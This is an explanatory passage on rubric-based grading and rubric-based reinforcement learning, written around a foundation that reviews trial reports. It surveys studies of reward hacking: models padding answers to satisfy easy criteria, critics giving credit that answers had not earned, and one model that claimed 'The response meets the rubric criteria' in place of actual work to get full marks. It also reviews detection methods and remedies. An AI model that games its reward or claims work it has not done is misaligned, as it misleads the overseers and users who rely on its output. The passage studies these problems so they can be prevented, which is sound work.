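So far the foundation's critic has only judged reports whose authors had never seen the rubric. Suppose the staff also want a model that drafts trial reports from researchers' data, and decide to train it on the critic's scores. This is rubric-based reinforcement learning, and one round goes as follows:

1. The model receives a task, such as the data from one trial, and writes several drafts.
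2. The critic checks every draft against the rubric, and the combination rule turns its verdicts into a score.
3. The software compares each draft's score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model so that above-average drafts become slightly more likely and below-average drafts slightly less.
5. The adjusted model goes on to another task.

The studies below mostly use the same method for steps 3 and 4, which gives each draft an "advantage":

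Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here rᵢ is the score of draft i. Suppose four drafts score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 when the five criteria count equally. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The draft that scored 0.8 meets every criterion except C4, the test of the most threatening rival explanation. The reviewer would reject it, but it scored higher than the other three, so training makes drafts like it more common.

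If all the drafts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the round doesn't change the model. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the investment firm Vanguard, where a small model was trained to rewrite search queries. With a pass-or-fail reward, scores differed within only 6.5% of groups. With a graded reward that combined an expert-derived rubric and measures of the search results, they differed within 44%, and the share of answers found in the top three results rose by up to 6%.

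The foundation's gate on C4 has the same weakness as a pass-or-fail reward. If no draft passes the gate, they all score zero and the model can't improve. The staff will be tempted to train on the weighted sum and keep the gate for final decisions.

### How much training on rubrics gains

Rubrics make good rewards by the usual measures. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model on HealthBench conversations with different rewards, then tested each version on conversations left out of training.

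| Reward during training | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| One overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that models wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that models wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the last three rows, the critic read the whole rubric and gave a single score, so no formula added up the verdicts. Physicians' rubrics did no better than the best model-written ones, even though HealthBench scores answers by physicians' criteria. One list of general criteria used for every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

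Later work reports further gains. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, first trained a model to imitate a larger one that could see the rubric, then applied rubric-based reinforcement learning. Their seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.673 on HealthBench, compared with 0.583 for reinforcement learning alone. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images. It scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than the same model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. This gain is smaller but more convincing, because many of the benchmarks have known answers.

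### Why an omission matters more in training

A rubric that omits something important can still measure existing reports fairly well. Researchers who state their limitations are probably more likely than others to test rival explanations, so even C5 gives some indication of whether a report is sound. Training can break this connection, because a model can learn to write a paragraph of limitations without doing anything else that careful researchers do. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about the critic's mistakes. These mistakes only add noise when the critic scores a fixed set of answers, but they become an incentive once a model trains on the scores.

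*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds that a weighted sum gives a criterion the same credit however hard it is to meet, so a model can raise its score most easily by meeting the easiest criteria. Under equal weights, for example, an interval (C2), a named rival (C3) and a paragraph of limitations (C5) each earn a draft 0.2, as much as a fair test of the main rival (C4). A model can soon learn to put the first three in every draft but will seldom produce the fourth, so training reinforces drafts that score 0.8 but lack a fair test of the main rival, the fault for which the reviewer rejected the tutoring report.

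Developers can look for such incentives before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Rewording an answer also moved the reward by about a point, so deleting the key advice made no clear difference. The foundation could run the same kind of test on a report that passes C4, by deleting its test of the main rival and adding a second paragraph of limitations.

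Bansal and colleagues used a different check. Before training, they compared the critic's rubric scores with experts' grades on a sample of about 100 query rewrites. This can reveal a rubric whose scores already differ from the experts' grades, but it doesn't cover rewrites unlike any in the sample, which training may produce.

### Credit that the answer has not earned

A model's training score can rise more than its answers improve, for two reasons. The critic may give credit an answer hasn't earned, or the rubric may leave out something important, so that an answer can earn its credit without being better. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed experiments to separate the two.

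They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection written by models. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak critic (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong critic (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel. At regular checkpoints, the panel scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. Any difference between the panel's scores and the critic's therefore came from how the models applied the criteria, not from the criteria themselves.

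At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training critic had just begun to credit and asked what share of them the panel rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The sums run over every criterion for every test question, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the critic credits the criterion at this checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the critic newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 0.4.

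| Training critic | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weak critic's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so undeserved credit must have been accumulating. The rising rates alone don't show that the model was finding more ways to mislead the weak critic, because as real improvement slows, mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. The same problem appeared on HealthBench, which wasn't used in training. With the weak critic, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while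 with the strong critic it held up through the end of training.

The estimate is conservative because a critic's mistaken credit counts only if all three panel models reject the criterion. But the panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, its members scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on balanced F1. The weak critic scored about 75. The strong critic scored 80, within the panel's range, so some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each combination of critic and subject only once.

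GPT-5.4 described why the critic had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and the descriptions were then sorted into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented.

- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things and the critic accepts some of them. For instance, it credits C2 to a report that gives the sample size but no uncertainty interval.
- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The answer never states what the criterion requires, and the critic infers it. A report mentions a "control group", and the critic concludes that the trial assigned pupils by lot.
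- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The critic accepts something related but different. It credits a survey of pupils' enjoyment as a test of whether keen pupils explain the gain.

The weak critic made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. The first kind of error is a reason for the foundation to split C2 before training on it, even though its staff had good reasons to combine the two parts when they only wanted to judge reports.

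A developer who can't afford a panel needs another way to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable the same model found those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as training succeeds. In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores and was smallest within 100 steps of their peak, while the weak critic's scores didn't indicate when to stop. Because this check also relies on the rubric, it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

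### Higher scores under a strong critic

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model they had trained with the strong critic against answers from the original model. When the panel of three models judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

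The researchers' explanation is that a rubric can easily list what an answer should include, but not every way in which it can be wrong, padded or misleading. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight in the 500 rubrics they examined. Training raised the share of these criteria that were met from 27.6% to 42.5%. For criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content, the share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because nobody trained a second model on rubrics with more penalties.

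The "rubric-free" judgements also relied on more guidance than the name suggests. The judges were models instructed to score completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score. They also had to count false claims and rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These instructions reflect a reasonable view of good medical advice, but they are close to a rubric, and they favour the original model's shorter answers. The comparison shows that the training rubric gave little weight to qualities that another sensible standard includes, but it doesn't show which answers physicians would prefer.

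*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to physicians' views because it tests the trained model on criteria that physicians wrote and the training never used. Its "coverage" score uses HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. Its "appropriateness" score uses a separate set of physicians' criteria about whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets. After a four-billion-parameter model was trained on a weighted sum, its coverage rose 5.5 points, from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell 28.1 points, from 54.1 to 26.0.

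One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness fell by 20 points within the first 50 steps.

The researchers also asked two models to choose between answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%, so a study with only one of these judges would have reached a conclusion that depended on which it used. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. Training on a weighted sum doesn't make answers worse in every field, and a single model's preference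 is weak evidence that it has made them worse.

### Omitted criteria or added scores

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage to what the rubric leaves out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed decision. Its main evidence comes from training runs that changed the reward, in several cases without changing the wording of any criterion.

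| Reward in training (medicine) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the critic | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One rewritten group with everything in it | 33.5 | 36.9 |

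Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness, so length alone wasn't the cause. Changing how the criteria were combined recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 lost points. Asking the critic for one overall score worked as well as the more elaborate methods. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results from a single score. When the critic doesn't add up points for separate criteria, the model can't raise its score as easily by meeting many easy ones.

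But the combination rule can't explain the whole loss. In the last row there is only one group, so nothing is added between groups, yet appropriateness is still 17 points below the untrained model's. The paper attributes the remaining loss to addition between groups, which can't account for this gap. The most likely remaining cause is the one Mahmoud and colleagues proposed, that the criteria include too little about what an answer should avoid. The untrained model's appropriateness may also be high partly because its answers are cautious and cover very little, in which case some loss comes with covering more.

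A rubric's total score can also hide the fact that some scores within it are rising while others fall. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat answers into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, and tracked each through training. The total kept rising after communication style stopped improving. When they statistically removed what the dimensions had in common, the remaining scores for communication style and factual reliability declined. Conciseness scores fell steadily because the model listed redundant or irrelevant content to meet other criteria. Training can therefore make a model worse at something the rubric rewards, if conflicting criteria carry more weight. A developer could detect this without an outside judge by plotting each dimension separately.

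### Six remedies

Researchers have proposed several remedies, which act on different parts of the process.

| Remedy | What it changes | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger critics | What decides whether an answer meets a criterion | The critic's errors |
| Shortcut-aware grading | What the critic accepts as evidence | The critic's errors |
| Rubric Dropout | Which criteria count in a given round | Neither directly, but it makes repeated shortcuts pay less often |
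| Protocol-level rubrics | How verdicts combine | The weighted sum, and any omission that someone thinks to name |
| Balancing dimensions | How much each quality counts | Uneven weight among the criteria, but not omissions |
| Recovering missing dimensions | What enters the reward beside the rubric | The rubric's omissions |

A stronger critic is the simplest remedy for undeserved credit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, it also reduced the loss in overall quality, as measured by the rubric-free judges, from 2.26 points to 0.95. Some loss remained because the stronger critic applied the same incomplete rubric. A stronger critic also costs much more to run, and training needs a verdict on every criterion for every draft.

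Yu and colleagues reduce the critic's role instead. For a criterion with a known answer, a model only extracts a value from the response, and ordinary code compares it with the correct one. The model can't see the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. A critic judges the remaining criteria, and if an essential criterion fails, the whole reward is zero. The foundation could check sample sizes this way, since researchers submit their data, but no code can decide whether a test could have favoured the main rival.

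Shortcut-aware grading deals with answers that merely claim to be good. Wang and colleagues found such answers from a model trained first on a larger model's complete answers and then on rubric scores. When asked for a physics derivation, the model described the derivation without giving it, stated that "The response meets the rubric criteria", and received full marks. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers to science questions. When the same critic regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For their final comparisons, the researchers also had a critic quote supporting text for each criterion about content.

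They used this grading only to evaluate finished models, so it isn't clear whether a model trained against it would learn a subtler shortcut. How a model is trained before reinforcement learning may matter as much as the grading. When the first stage had the student write its own answers and match the larger model's choice of words at each point, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers after reinforcement learning, and regrading barely changed the score. Neither this grading nor the different first stage supplies anything the rubric leaves out.

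In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the same critic and criteria but ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria in each round. They use the same selection for every answer to a prompt so that the scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one general criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. When they trained on full rubrics, a stronger judge's scores on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while the training critic's scores kept rising. Over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's scores averaged 28.2 with full rubrics and 30.1 with half the criteria missing. In science, the averages were 50.4 and 57.4.

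Dropout mostly slows the decline. The best medical score was 31.5 with dropout and 31.2 without, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain almost nothing from it. In science, scores still fell 16.4 points from their peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect, because a shortcut still raises the score as long as one copy remains. If three criteria require the same thing and the software drops each with a probability of one half, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which worked better. If the software ignored two of the foundation's five criteria each round, C4 would be missing from two rounds in five, and in those rounds a draft without a test could get full marks.

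Protocol-level rubrics, the remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, do the opposite and tie criteria together. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group's weight counts toward the score only if all its criteria hold and its "failure clause", such as a ban on delaying urgent care, isn't triggered. Suppose the foundation puts C2 to C5 in one group, and the model's drafts meet C4 10% of the time and each of the others 90% of the time, independently. A small improvement on C5 then raises the expected score in proportion to the chance that the other three hold, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.08. For C4, that chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The same improvement therefore raises the expected score nine times as much on C4, the hardest criterion, as on an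 easy one, whereas in an equally weighted sum it would raise the score by the same amount on either.

The failure clauses can repair an omission only if their author foresaw it, and removing them lowered appropriateness by just 2.3 points. Large groups also bring back the problem of equal scores. With a single group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers had identical rewards. Even with the best version, the model was far less appropriate after training than before.

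Xia and colleagues' balancing method keeps the qualities separate. It calculates an advantage within each dimension and then averages them, so a dimension with ten criteria counts no more than one with two. They tested it directly against dropout, though few of these studies test one another's methods. On chat questions, late in training, the plain rubric reward scored 67.4, the better dropout setting 69.5 and balancing 72.5. On HealthBench, where the training rubrics were already fairly even, balancing scored 55.7 and dropout 55.5. Averaging the dimensions' raw scores did worse than the plain rubric reward, because dimensions whose scores varied widely dominated. Balancing depends on how someone divides up the criteria, and it can't protect a quality that no criterion mentions. It also wouldn't help the foundation while every draft fails C4, since a dimension in which all drafts score the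 same has no effect on the average.

Only the last remedy looks for omissions that nobody has named. Xia and colleagues took a reward model that predicts which chat answers people prefer. They removed the part of its score that the rubric's dimensions could predict, and added the remainder to the reward as another dimension. The remainder is meant to capture qualities that influence people's preferences but are missing from the rubric. On chat questions this scored 79.6, their best result. But the preference model alone scored 77.1, nearly ten points more than the rubric alone, so most of the improvement came from using preferences at all.

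The remainder also contains anything else the rubric doesn't explain, including any bias the preference model has toward length or neat formatting, and the method can't separate these from a missing quality. Xia and colleagues tested the method only on chat because no suitable preference models for science or medicine were readily available. None exists for trial reports either. The foundation has one reviewer's past decisions, and training a preference model usually takes many comparisons.

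## Using examples, comparisons and human decisions beside the criteria

The foundation's rubric still can't specify how large a gap between evidence and conclusion the reviewer will accept. She judges this every time she reads a report, so her decisions contain information that the criteria lack. The staff could give the critic some of her decisions as graded examples, rank reports by comparing them in pairs, train a critic on her past verdicts, or have her decide certain cases herself.

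### Graded examples

Exam boards that mark essays in bulk often give their markers anchor papers, which are sample essays with agreed marks. Unlike Hillegas's samples, anchor papers usually come with a written guide, so markers have both a description of an essay that deserves a 4 and an example of one. Most marking projects use only a few anchors, so markers can struggle to match a very unusual essay to any of them.

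ShotJudge, the grading method in *Xpertbench*, gives an AI critic one such example for each task:

1. GPT-5 writes an answer to the task.
2. Experts decide whether this answer meets each criterion in the rubric, and write a reason for each verdict.
3. Senior experts check the verdicts and reasons.
4. The critic, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the task, the rubric and the graded answer, then grades another model's answer on the same criteria.

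The criteria and weights stay the same, so the example can only change how the critic interprets each criterion. To test the method, the researchers subtracted the critic's rate of disagreement with experts from its rate of agreement. The result was 52.0%, which would mean 76% agreement and 24% disagreement if there were no ties. They describe this as significantly better than critics without an example, but give no figure for those critics beside the claim, so the size of the gain is unclear. The method also needs so much expert labour that the team applied it to only 245 of the 1,346 tasks.

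The foundation would need fewer examples, because all its reports are of one kind. The most useful examples are reports that the reviewer only just accepts or only just rejects. She accepted one version of the tutoring report and rejected another that differed only in where it stated a limitation, and that pair shows her standard more precisely than an excellent report and a terrible one would. The staff should include her reasons so that the critic doesn't have to infer which difference mattered. They should also vary the irrelevant features, because if every rejected example describes a trial at two schools, the critic may treat the small number of schools as the fault.

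### Comparing works in pairs

A marker with anchor papers still has to place each essay on a scale. In comparative judgement, judges only choose the better of two works, and software turns many such choices into scores. The method grew out of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 argument that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time. Walland and Benton (2026) tried it with exam markers in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. They asked for "holistic and intuitive" choices guided by the exam's broad objectives and told the markers that gut reaction was fine, which lets a judge count faults that nobody has listed.

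The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which *OSCAR* (2026) used to rank six language models from 1,689 human votes. It gives each work a score, and the probability that work 1 beats work 2 depends on the difference between their scores:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and e is about 2.718. The software looks for the scores that best fit the judges' choices. Adding the same amount to every score does not change any probability, so analysts often make the scores sum to zero.

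Suppose the reading report beats the spelling report in three comparisons out of four, and the spelling report beats the tutoring report in three out of four. A 75% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of about 1.10, so the scores are 1.10 for reading, 0 for spelling and −1.10 for tutoring. Nobody has compared the reading report with the tutoring report, but their scores differ by 2.20, so the formula predicts that reading would win 90% of the time.

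Simply counting wins is often good enough. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published studies and found that results based on raw scores were less reliable and valid than those from the statistical model in only about a fifth of cases.

The scores rank reports but don't show which ones are good enough, because the best of ten bad reports still comes top. The staff could solve this by adding reports that the reviewer has already accepted or rejected and setting the pass mark between the two groups. Comparisons also produce a winner where a rubric leaves a pair undecided, because each judge makes her own trade-off. But the result doesn't show what that trade-off was, and Sickinger (2025) notes in *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements* that researchers know little about what judges base their choices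 on.

Walland and Benton measured how much work pairwise judgement takes, comparing it with ordinary marking and with a quicker "levels-only" scheme, in which markers chose a level for each of two broad qualities without choosing an exact mark within that level. Fifteen experienced markers judged English essays from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16. "Predictive value" is the correlation between an essay's score and the same pupil's mark on a similar essay in another exam.

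| Method | Hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker, full mark scheme | 149 | .50 to .73 (from other studies) | .60 to .64 |
| Three markers, levels only | 157 | .84 | .71 |
| Pairs, 10 comparisons per essay | 304 | .75 | .71 |
| Pairs, 18 comparisons per essay | 548 | .86 | .74 |

The reliability figures come from different scales, so they are only roughly comparable. The predictive values are safer to compare, and they show three quick markers doing as well as ten comparisons in about half the time. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, had already suggested that any advantage of comparisons over ordinary marking comes from combining more judgements. If so, the foundation would gain less from comparisons than an exam board would, because it wants only one reviewer's standard.

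She would also have a lot of reading to do. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that ten comparisons per work are generally enough. For a thousand reports, that is still 5,000 pairs. They also recommend a reliability of at least .8, and Walland and Benton's essays needed about 14 comparisons each to reach it.

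### AI judges in pairwise comparisons

AI critics can make the comparisons much more cheaply. No More Marking sells this service to schools, so its results warrant some caution. It first had language models mark each piece of writing separately, but they made baffling errors, and it found that comparisons worked much better. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils in Years 7 to 9 at 177 UK secondary schools, most of which gave 90% of the comparisons to AI. The AI agreed with 83% of the teachers' 133,983 decisions. *The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, who both work for the organisation, puts agreement between two people at about 85%. Schools Week reported a wider gap in an earlier trial, with 81% for the AI and 87% for people.

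No More Marking explains that it combined all the comparisons, most of them by AI, into a single scale, and that the 83% is the share of teachers' decisions in which the piece the teacher chose had the higher score. The figure therefore measures agreement with the scale, not between one AI verdict and one human verdict on the same pair. This probably raises it, because a scale built from many judgements contains less random error than a single verdict, and this one also includes the teachers' own decisions.

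Most disagreements were over pieces with similar scores. Half involved a gap of 15 points or less on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80. No More Marking attributes all the very large disagreements it has seen to human error. In the largest, a teacher rejected a good piece whose handwriting was hard to read, but which the AI had transcribed accurately. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the seller.

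No More Marking's claims about time also need checking. It assumes that a teacher needs two hours to mark 30 essays with a rubric, one hour to compare them, and six minutes if AI does 90% of the comparing. But Walland and Benton found that when people made ten comparisons per essay, comparing took about twice as long as ordinary marking. AI may still save a lot of time.

Some evidence comes from outside No More Marking and doesn't depend on its data. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025), who work for the consultancy Deloitte, tested their own method, in which language models compare essays from existing test collections. Scores based on these comparisons were more accurate than scores the models gave directly. A thousand essays form 499,500 possible pairs, so the researchers trained a small neural network to derive scores from a sample of them.

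*Beyond the Black Box*, by the rival seller RM Compare, summarises a 2026 study of 90 essays in Arabic. GPT-4o's comparisons had a reliability of .98, against .83 for experts, but its scores correlated only .67 with the experts' scores. Crowdsourced workers' scores correlated .68 with the experts'. GPT-4o therefore judged very consistently, but by a standard that only partly matched the experts' own.

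Some AI judges are less consistent than that. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, found inconsistencies in language models' comparisons and extended the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each judge's reliability alongside the scores. This worked better than averaging the judges equally. Judges with fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, tended to get higher reliability estimates. A judge that avoids cycles ranks consistently, but the foundation would still have to check whether its ranking matches the reviewer's.

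### Critics that learn from verdicts

Polanyi's argument implies that the reviewer can't tell the staff everything she knows, but a program can still find patterns in her decisions. The formulas that Dawes described imitated clinicians' judgements, but they needed a list of measurements to combine. A language model can learn from whole reports, so it can pick up a property that nobody has listed.

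One common way to train such a critic uses the Bradley-Terry formula again. The model scores two reports, and the formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the reviewer's preferred report would win. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the preferred report scores 1.10 higher, the probability is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.29. If it scores 1.10 lower, the probability is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.39. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over many pairs, and reviewers don't have to write down why they preferred a report.

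Specialised training can make up for a model's smaller size. In *How well can LLMs grade essays in Arabic?*, the best of several large language models reached a weighted kappa of 0.67 on students' essays, while a smaller model based on BERT, an older language model, reached 0.88. Researchers usually train BERT-based graders on work that people have already marked. Learning from experts' preferences also worked fairly well for OpenAI's GDPval grader.

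These results answer part of the tacit-knowledge argument, because a critic can learn a person's standard without anyone stating it. But the training data contain only the reviewer's decisions, not her reasons, and some of those reasons may be bad. If she is lenient towards research teams she admires, the critic may learn to favour their names. It may also learn to reward incidental features such as tables, and it may disagree with her on new kinds of trial.

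Surface cues influence current models. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a study of more than 750 undergraduate psychology essays, in which AI systems gave the same degree class as human markers only about half the time. According to the project's report for the university, the systems gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with complex sentences, varied vocabulary and words that signal connections between ideas. They also agreed with one another more than with human markers. The study shows that several critics can agree because they share a bias, but it doesn't show what training on these markers' verdicts would do, because the systems were general-purpose models.

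The staff can test for such cues as they did with the matched pairs, for instance by removing the researchers' names from fifty old reports to see whether the scores change. This only tests cues that somebody has thought of. Christodoulou, who reviews the large disagreements at No More Marking, says she can't find a way to earn an undeserved top mark from its AI judges. That is weak evidence that the judges can't be gamed, because training a model against a critic can produce shortcuts nobody had imagined. She and Wheadon also list protection against gaming as work still to do.

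Nobody can read the standard that a critic has learned in training. A researcher whose report gets a low score doesn't find out what to fix, and the staff can't check whether the foundation would defend the reason for the score. Christodoulou suggests that human markers may be equally opaque, and the lecturers who used criteria to justify marks they had already chosen are some evidence for this. But when the staff show the reviewer a pattern in her decisions, she can defend it or realize it is wrong and give it up, and the foundation can hold her responsible for either choice.

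For these reasons, the staff would do better to run a learned critic alongside the rubric than to replace the rubric with it. Where the two disagree on a report, the rubric may be missing a criterion, and the staff can look for it much as developers look for missing dimensions in a training reward. The foundation would first need enough of the reviewer's decisions to train the critic. Adding other reviewers' decisions would supply more data but would also mix in their standards.

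### Which cases to send to a person

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, says in *Principles of AI use in marking* that using AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark breaks its rules. The foundation has no such rule, but its reviewer can read perhaps 300 of the 3,000 reports that arrive in a year, so it has to choose which reports the reviewer reads.

The reports on which the critic is least confident are an obvious choice for the reviewer to read. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two researchers labelled the same 204 comparisons. They agreed 55% of the time where the AI judge was least confident and 82% of the time where it was most confident. Low confidence therefore picks out cases that people find hard too. One person's reading may not be enough to settle such cases, so the reviewer's experienced colleague should also read some of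 them.

But a critic can be confidently wrong. The University of Cambridge researchers found that the models gave middling marks to almost everything, which made them especially inaccurate on the best and worst essays. They were also unreliable at the boundaries between degree classes. An outstanding report of an unfamiliar kind might get an ordinary score without any sign of doubt. The staff therefore divide the reviewer's 300 readings among four groups:

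- 120 reports that the critic can't assess, or on which its verdict changes when the software runs it again
- 80 reports on which the rubric and another method disagree
- 50 reports that the rubric accepts, since many of its mistakes in the earlier test were wrong acceptances
- 50 reports picked at random from the rest

Only the random group can reveal faults shared by every automatic method. But it contains just 50 reports, so even if the reviewer finds no mistakes in them, the error rate in the rest could plausibly be as high as 6%.

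### Overriding the rubric

In one of these readings, the reviewer rejects a report on a vocabulary program because the company that sells the program wrote the test. The report passes the gate on C4 and meets every other criterion, but none of the criteria cover who wrote the test. The staff need a way to accept her decision without letting her ignore the rubric whenever she likes.

1. The software records the rubric's result before she sees it, and nobody changes that record.
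2. She enters her decision, the passage that prompted it and a reason in general terms, such as "the seller wrote the only test".
3. Her colleague checks that the passage says what she claims and that the reason concerns the work, not the people who wrote it.
4. The researchers receive the reason and can answer it, for example by supplying results from an independent test.

If she cannot put her reason into words, the colleague reads the report without knowing either result. If he also rejects it, the override stands and the report joins the graded examples. If he accepts it, the rubric's result stands and the staff keep the case on file. This rule will sometimes overrule a correct intuition, but the foundation could not explain the alternative to the researchers.

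Overrides should also be fairly rare, because part of the advantage of formulas is their consistency, and a reviewer who adjusts every result loses it. The staff can check whether the overrides improve on the rubric by having the colleague judge a sample of overridden reports blind, mixed with others. If the reviewer overrides one report in four, the rubric probably needs rewriting.

Twice a year, the staff sort the recorded reasons. Suppose four reports failed because the seller had written the tests. The staff draft a criterion: "If the seller wrote the test, the report also gives results from an independent test." They apply it to 200 old reports and find that it would change nine decisions. The reviewer agrees with seven of the changes. In the other two cases, an outside body had checked the seller's test before the trial, so the staff reword the criterion to allow for that and try the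 new version on reports that nobody has used yet.

If a reason for an override has come up only once, the staff keep it in the record but don't add it to the rubric. According to Sadler's sampling argument, adding a criterion for every override would make the rubric longer without making the next surprise less likely. The staff date each version of the rubric so a later reader can tell criteria drift from a careless decision.

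### What fixed criteria protect

Fixed criteria let researchers find out what the foundation wants before they run a trial. If the foundation rejects a report, they can check the verdict against the published list and object if a rival's report was treated differently. An override makes the criteria a less reliable guide to what the foundation wants and gives researchers less basis for challenging its verdicts.

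Predictability also has drawbacks. Without overrides, the foundation would fund the vocabulary program because of results on a test that its seller wrote, and sellers who read the criteria would learn that they could do this again. The foundation would also have to treat two reports alike even when they differ in a way that any careful reader would consider decisive, which isn't very fair. But overrides in a researcher's favour can do harm too. If the foundation can afford only one larger trial, accepting one report on an unlisted ground means turning down another that met the published criteria.

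The staff can keep most of the protection by announcing in advance that the reviewer has the power to override, and by limiting that power. They publish the criteria and say that the reviewer may also reject a report for a serious fault in its evidence or conclusion, if she gives a written reason. New criteria apply only to trials that start after the staff publish them, because researchers can't change the test they used last year. Until then, the reviewer has to decide similar cases one at a time, and the staff check that she treats them alike. A university that has promised students a fixed list, or an exam board facing thousands of appeals, might reasonably allow fewer exceptions than a foundation spending its own money.

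| Method | Loss that it addresses | Transparency that it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Graded examples | Words don't show where the reviewer draws a line | Researchers can read the examples but have to infer the rule |
| Comparative judgement | Separate criteria miss the impression of the whole, and fixed weights miss the trade-offs | A report gets a rank without a reason, and the rank depends on the other reports |
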